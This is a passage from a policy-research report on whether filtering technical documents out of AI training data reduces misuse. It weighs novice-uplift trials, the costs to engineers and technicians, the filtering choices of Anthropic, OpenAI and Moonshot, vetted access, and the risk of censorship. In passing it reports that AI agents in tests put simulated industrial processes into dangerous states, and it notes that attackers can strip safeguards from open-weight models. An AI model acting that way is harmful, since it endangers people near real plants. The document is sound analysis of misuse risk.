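Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Documents rarely contain it, so a model that learned from documents may not be able to teach it. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle in hazardous work, AI will help novices little, and adding manuals to the training data or removing them will change that help even less.

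This would explain why models score well on written tests but help less in a laboratory. A test question presents the relevant facts, already selected and stated in technical terms. A novice at a bench has to notice what went wrong, describe it and carry out the advice by hand. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) adds that tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments. Anthropic accepts that even a perfect written protocol would leave a large gap between planning the work and doing it.

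In Active Site's trial, participants with and without access to AI models rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

The results for individual tasks fit the argument less well. Growing cells depends on clean technique and visual judgement, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard. But more than half of the internet group succeeded, and it was also the task on which models helped most clearly. Models did worse at assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner,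 but were no more likely to request the right ones because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

SecureBio and RAND reached a similar conclusion when they analysed the participants' chat transcripts in November 2026. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, including on the choice of DNA pieces. A repeat of the trial with current models would probably find more uplift on that task, though accurate advice helps only if people follow it and have the manual skill to carry it out.

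Better documents might not have prevented the mistakes. The participants already had the DNA sequences, and the models had to work out which pieces fitted together, which is closer to reasoning over supplied information than to recalling a manual. An industrial equivalent might be choosing parts for a pump from a complete catalogue, where a model could have learned every entry and still pick parts that don't fit.

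A common reply to the tacit-knowledge argument is that models can guide troubleshooting. A novice can describe or photograph a failed attempt, get a list of likely causes and try again, which might replace some of the practice or mentoring the work normally requires. Active Site's data neither confirm this nor rule it out. About 60% of participants with access to models uploaded images, but neither the number of images nor the amount of use predicted success at growing cells. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. Participants could also have used the models poorly, and METR warns that trials can understate what people will achieve once they have had more time to learn.

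Novices can make two mistakes with a model's advice. They may follow a wrong answer because they don't know enough to question it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Novices may also reject a right answer. In the Scale AI trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. As models become more accurate, accepting wrong answers should matter less and rejecting right ones should matter more. Experts probably make both mistakes less often, so results for novices may understate uplift for a process engineer.

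Tacit knowledge will also be a bigger barrier in some industrial work than in others. Running a chemical process involves handling materials, listening to machinery and noticing when something smells wrong. Much of the work on an industrial controller is done through software, and in the tests on real controllers, AI agents sometimes put a simulated process into a dangerous state without a human operator. The need for practical skill would protect a plant less there. An attacker is more likely to be limited by access to the system and knowledge of what its settings do, and documents can supply some of that knowledge.

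### Why these trials cannot isolate documents

Every trial described here varied whether people could use a model, or which finished model they used, but not what a model had trained on. Any uplift reflects the combined effect of the model's pretraining data, later training and ability to reason, so a large uplift wouldn't show that technical manuals were responsible. The manuals could matter even if the uplift was small, because the hands-on work or a safeguard might have held participants back. Participants could also look up many of the same documents online, and some of the models could search the web.

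None of these trials compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. Researchers have trained such pairs, but the largest public ones have only about seven billion parameters. Either version would probably help novices too little for a trial to detect a difference. A useful trial would need a pair strong enough to help people with real work, so a developer would have to pay to train a frontier model twice.

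With one model trained on the documents and another trained with them filtered out, researchers could measure how much of the uplift comes from the documents by randomly assigning people to use the internet alone, the filtered model or the unfiltered one. They would also need to run both model groups with and without web search, because a search tool might supply what the filter removed.

The number of people needed would be a serious obstacle. If a share p₁ of people succeed with the unfiltered model and p₂ with the filtered one, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

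n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If 65% of people could repair a machine with the unfiltered model and 58% with the filtered one, n would be about 750 in each group. The trial would then need about 1,500 people, ten times as many as Active Site recruited. If the documents made a difference of 20 points instead of seven, fewer than 100 people in each group would be enough.

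Short questions would make the trial cheaper. The ten people who answered Scale AI's written questions each answered many of them and served as their own comparison group, so the researchers needed far fewer participants. Researchers could use the same design to switch people between a filtered and an unfiltered model without telling them which they were using. This would measure whether people gave better answers about a machine, but not whether they could repair it.

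## What removal costs legitimate users

Researchers could also compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one to measure how much usefulness is lost for legitimate work. The filtering experiments looked for that loss mainly in general tests and neighbouring subjects, but the people most likely to notice it work in the subject the filter removes.

### Who depends on this material

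Plant operators use these documents to look up what an alarm means and which valve to close first. Process-safety engineers, who design and check the systems that prevent leaks and explosions, need to know the same limits that a saboteur would want to exceed. Maintenance technicians need details of the particular machines they repair, and security staff need to understand how an intruder could misuse a plant's controllers. Researchers and students use the documents more broadly, often to learn how real equipment differs from textbook descriptions.

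How much legitimate users lose depends on what other sources they have. An operator at a large refinery has manuals on site, a supplier to phone and colleagues who have seen the fault before. If the model can no longer help with the machine, the operator loses some time. A contractor servicing a thirty-year-old pump whose maker has closed may have none of these. The last public copy of the manual might have been on a website that has since disappeared, and a model trained on it could then be the contractor's best source. Students usually have no employer with a technical library. People outside big organisations therefore probably lose the most, and a developer would also find it hardest to confirm that they are legitimate users.

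When Rathi and Radford removed medical text, their models still answered health questions, but with many more errors. If filtering engineering documents has the same effect, an operator might accept an invented pressure limit, which is worse than getting no answer and opening the manual. Filtering could therefore make accidents a little more likely, even if it also makes sabotage a little harder. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often people rely on a model for such figures without checking them.

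### Why general tests can miss the loss

A general test covers many subjects, and very few of its questions depend on a niche document. A specialist may ask such questions all day. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the shares of a person's questions that fall into each subject, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the percentage points of accuracy that filtering costs in each, then

average loss = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + …

The same formula gives the drop in a test score when the test's mix of questions replaces the person's. In the following invented example, filtering lowers scores by 40 points on questions about particular equipment and by 3 points on general engineering questions, and doesn't change scores on other questions.

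| | Share on other subjects | Share on general engineering | Share on particular equipment | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Engineering student | 40% | 50% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Maintenance technician | 20% | 20% | 60% | 24.6 |

The technician's loss is more than 180 times the loss in the test score. MMLU, the general exam-style test used in several of the filtering studies, has about 14,000 questions. At a score of 45%, its sampling error is about 0.4 points, three times the loss in the first row, so a developer who ran only this test would find no significant damage.

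The average can also understate the effect on a whole job. Suppose a repair requires five separate facts that the technician can get only from the model. If the model gets each fact right 90% of the time, it will get all five right 59% of the time. If filtering lowers its accuracy on each fact to 70%, the chance of getting all five right falls to 17%.

Rathi and Radford's medical filters produced a milder version of this gap in real models. The filters damaged answers to health questions far more than answers to ordinary requests. The health questions came from everyday web searches, so this is a measured loss to legitimate users, although the models were small and Rathi and Radford deliberately removed the whole subject.

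### Tests closer to specialist work

The protein experiment comes closest to measuring how much a filter hinders professionals. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing virus proteins from the training data made their models worse at predicting how mutations affect such proteins and which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The damage was concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans. Someone designing a vaccine or an antiviral drug may want those same predictions, so the drop in accuracy that the study counts as success also estimates how much usefulness the model loses for that person.

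The share of users who lose out depends on the kind of model. As AISI explains, specialised biological models train mostly on biological data and are typically open-weight. Biologists will make up a much larger share of their users than of a general chatbot's, so the same filter might inconvenience many of a biological model's users but hardly any of a chatbot's. These biologists could also undo the filtering cheaply if they had the missing sequences and knew how to train the model.

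Tests also exist for the work of defending computer systems. *MiST* (2026) is about adding cybersecurity text during mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. Its evaluation covers threat intelligence (identifying attackers and their methods) and detecting flaws in code. One of the test collections, SECURE, draws on industrial control systems. A developer that removed security text could run tests like these on versions of its model trained with and without that text and report the difference.

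Such a comparison would need care, because a corpus often contains the test questions. *MiST* searched its training data for text matching 27,201 test passages, and the whole cleaning process removed about 3.8% of the candidate examples. Without this step, a security filter might lower a model's score partly by deleting pages that contained the answers. The developer would then overestimate how much real knowledge defenders had lost.

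### Anthropic's account and O'Brien's reply

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, publicly explained why the company had decided that filtering was a poor way to prevent misuse of chemistry and biology. Wei acknowledged that filtering is appealing because a model that knows little about a dangerous subject cannot help much, even when someone gets past its refusals or steals its weights.

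Removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively little effect on what Anthropic's models could do in those fields. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very wide range of chemistry and biology. That would make the model much less useful to scientists, and Wei was unsure the reduction in risk would justify it. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that monitor for misuse while people use the model, because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

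This seems to conflict with the more encouraging experiment by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, but the drop they measured was small in absolute terms. A company deciding whether to release a far stronger model needs the remaining ability to be low, and a moderate reduction may leave it too high.

One participant in the discussion of Wei's post said that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for stricter safeguards, but could not show conclusively that this worked. This account is second-hand, though Anthropic did release the model under the stricter safeguards.

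O'Brien replied that people outside the company would need more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. Wei had not said how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost compared with an unfiltered version, or whether the filter was a simple word list or a multi-stage process. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones. These are fair criticisms, especially of the claim about lost usefulness, because Wei predicted the loss from a sufficiently strong filter without giving a measurement that others could check.

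O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with related harmless text. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, replacing the removed documents with more general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

In engineering, replacement would help some users more than others. Extra text about how pumps work in general could keep a model useful to a student, but it would not contain the valve-opening order a technician needs for a particular pump. Because replacement would also raise scores on general engineering tests, a developer could truthfully report repairing most of the measured damage even if the model's answers to the technician were as bad as before.

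Wei noted that the tradeoff might differ for other threats, and thought filtering was more promising for subjects with little or no dual-use information. By that standard, industrial engineering is a poor candidate, because most of its hazardous information is also safety information.

O'Brien accepted that the trade-off is debatable for a model like Claude, which runs on computers that its developer controls and has other safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off external checks and train away its refusals, so limiting what the model knows is more valuable. By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had become more worried about relying on filtering for open-weight models too, since an attacker can retrain the model on the missing documents or supply them alongside a question. Legitimate users who cannot find the documents therefore bear the full loss, while a well-prepared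 attacker who has them loses little.

### Moonshot's trimmed model

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 allows a rare comparison between a production model and a version trained without the same removal. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

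As Maier describes it, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but the company traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

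The hacking score fell from 90.5% to 81%, so the failure rate doubled. The test involved recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The model had three attempts at each task and received the source code and a short hint.

Some of that fall may hurt defenders, because security teams sometimes build a working attack on their own systems to confirm that a flaw is serious and decide what to repair first. But defenders can often find and fix a flaw without exploiting it, so the test may be a poor measure of how well the trimmed model does most of their work. Baptista reports that Moonshot defends open-weight models partly by arguing that they help organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. If that is an important benefit, the company should test whether removing security data reduced it.

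The effect on ordinary programming is also unclear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 61.2% on an internal test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The removal clearly did not ruin the model for programmers, but K3.1 Pro also received much more later training than K3, which could hide a loss. Measuring any loss would require a programming score for the version that kept the security data, which neither Baptista nor Maier reports.

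Other available models limit how much the removal hinders both defenders and attackers. Either can get the missing ability by downloading DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which Constantin reports scored 85.7% on the same hacking test by Moonshot's count. The removal therefore took K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it, which fits Moonshot's aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. If every developer of open-weight models removed the same material, attackers and defenders would both find it harder to get that ability elsewhere.

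K3.1 Pro builds on K3's original pretraining, so it may have kept much of the background knowledge that programmers and defenders need. That may also be one reason the hacking score stayed so high.

### OpenAI's filtered models

In the model card for its open-weight model gpt-oss, a technical description published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had removed harmful text from the pretraining data, particularly text about biological hazards. It reused filters it had developed for GPT-4o, which people could use only through OpenAI's services and those of its partners. OpenAI had therefore already used filtering in building at least one very widely used model.

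The card does not estimate what biologists or chemists lost. Most GPT-4o users had no obvious reason to complain about missing laboratory knowledge, but this is weak evidence that the loss was small, since most of them never needed that knowledge.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that it still performed below o3, one of the company's closed models. The biology training included web browsing, and a browser can supply much of what a filter removes from pretraining data. Testing with a browser is suitable for estimating the worst an attacker could do, but it could underestimate how much filtering hurts a scientist who runs the downloaded model offline.

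### The case for accepting some loss

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports filtering despite these drawbacks. It calls careful selection of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it releases the weights, copies can spread across borders and nobody can recall them all. On this view, giving up some useful knowledge is reasonable if no later safeguard will last.

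Bengio and colleagues also recommend that developers share filters for material such as child sexual abuse images and protocols for biological weapons, because no developer benefits from having such material in a corpus. That argument is convincing for those examples but does not extend to industrial manuals, which make a model more useful to engineers and therefore more valuable to its developer. A shared list of industrial documents to remove would also leave the same gaps in every participating developer's model, so a technician who got a poor answer about a machine from one model could not simply try another.

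According to the consensus, experiments with pretraining data are expensive, slow and prone to error, and researchers do not yet understand which capabilities filtering can control. Filters also have to work in many languages. In industry, a plant may keep its logs in German and a supplier may write its manuals in Japanese. A filter that recognised hazardous text only in English would leave versions in other languages in the corpus. The model might then answer questions about a machine well or badly depending on which language its maker wrote in, with no benefit to safety.

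Much of the support for filtering comes from one study, Deep Ignorance, which the consensus cites for its finding that a filtered model resisted retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added later. Stephen Casper helped lead that study and was also one of the consensus's three lead writers. The case for accepting a large loss for specialists is weaker if the protection is as easy to remove as it was in the protein experiment, which came out three months after the consensus.

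### Separate access for vetted users

In the exchange with Wei, O'Brien proposed a way to reduce the loss. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data, then make two versions. The general version would go through the usual later training and serve more than 99% of users. The second version would first train on the removed documents and other sensitive text, and only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

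Continuing to pretrain the general version on the removed documents would produce a fuller version without the cost of pretraining two models. The experiments with continued pretraining suggest that the fuller version could become good at the missing subjects, though it might forget them more easily than a model that had seen the documents from the start. Roland and colleagues' method of steering a subject into a removable part of the network might avoid that problem, because the developer could train one model on everything and remove that part for the general version.

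O'Brien's proposal rests on the idea that a fairly small group of scientists needs the dual-use knowledge, while the danger comes mainly from the general public. That may be true of research on dangerous viruses, but boilers, pumps and industrial controllers are much more common, and the people who maintain them include self-employed contractors and staff at small water utilities. Many are not on any professional register that a developer could check.

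The share of specialists who get access may matter more than how good the fuller model is. Suppose filtering costs each specialist 20 points, and the fuller version restores 18 of them. If 70% of specialists have access, their average loss is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 points.

Making the fuller version perfect would reduce the loss to 6 points. Giving 90% of specialists access to it as it is would reduce the loss to 3.8 points. Wider access would also let in more people who might misuse the model or have their accounts stolen. Vetting offers little protection against someone with a genuine job and harmful intentions.

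Students are a particularly difficult case because they need the material to become specialists but do not yet have the job or qualifications to prove that need. A university could vouch for its students, but someone learning a trade alone would probably have to use the general version.

The other main proposal, from O'Brien and colleagues' original study, is to connect a filtered model to a restricted library of documents. This suits large industrial companies well, because they already decide which employees may read which manuals and could replace a document as soon as its maker revised it. An engineer could also open the cited page to check an answer, which is harder when the model answers from memory.

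A searchable library may not restore everything that filtering removes. At Nvidia, further training on the company's data improved a model's answers much more than retrieval did, though better models and search tools have probably narrowed that gap since 2023. A library also can't help a contractor whose pump has no surviving manual, unless the developer adds the documents it filtered out to the library.

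Some legitimate users need to run a model on their own computers. A nuclear operator, for example, may not be allowed to send plant data to an outside company, so a vetted online service would be little use to it. The operator could download a filtered open-weight model and train it on the plant's own manuals. This is practical for a large organisation with skilled staff, but much less so for a small utility.

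### Filtering as a tool of censorship

Control over what a model learns can be used for purposes other than safety. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for controlling models work equally well for anyone who has them. A filter that removes weapons research could remove an account of a massacre if someone gave it different examples.

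Chinese AI companies already use keyword lists to filter out politically unwelcome text early in building a model, according to a 2024 *Financial Times* article. Chinese authorities have also supported official collections of approved training text. Filtering can also affect models that nobody meant to censor. Some Western models give more censored answers in simplified Chinese, probably because state control has shaped much of the text available in that script.

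Removing information about industrial safety is also open to this kind of abuse. Reports on leaks, explosions and faulty equipment contain technical details that a government or company could call hazardous, but journalists and people who live near a plant need some of the same details to judge whether it is safe. A rule that removed all detailed accounts of industrial accidents could protect a negligent operator as well as the public.

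Using filtering to hide an accident is harder to notice than having the model refuse to discuss it. After a refusal, users at least know that information is being withheld and can look elsewhere. A model trained without documents about the accident may give a vague or invented answer, and users can't easily tell whether the information was deliberately removed or is missing for some other reason.

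Ball and Hackemann also present the view that such warnings are exaggerated. Governments can censor AI without these methods, for instance by banning a model, and courts and laws in democracies restrain some abuses. Filtering is also the most demanding method of control that Ball and Hackemann consider, because it requires access to the whole pretraining process, a lot of computing power and considerable expertise. A state with those resources could already remove text with keyword lists, so published safety research probably adds only a little to its power. The research may matter more for subtle removal, because classifiers can recognise a viewpoint or an abstract idea that no keyword identifies.

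Ball and Hackemann do not want researchers to stop work on alignment. They recommend more openness about how developers control their models, and enough competing models that users have a real choice. For industrial documents, full openness could help attackers, because a public list of everything a developer considered too dangerous to include would show them what to read. Ball and Hackemann suggest that developers could at least disclose their data and methods to independent auditors. An auditor with access to the removed documents could check whether a safety filter had also removed accident reports or political material, and engineers could help judge how much ordinary maintenance text it had removed.
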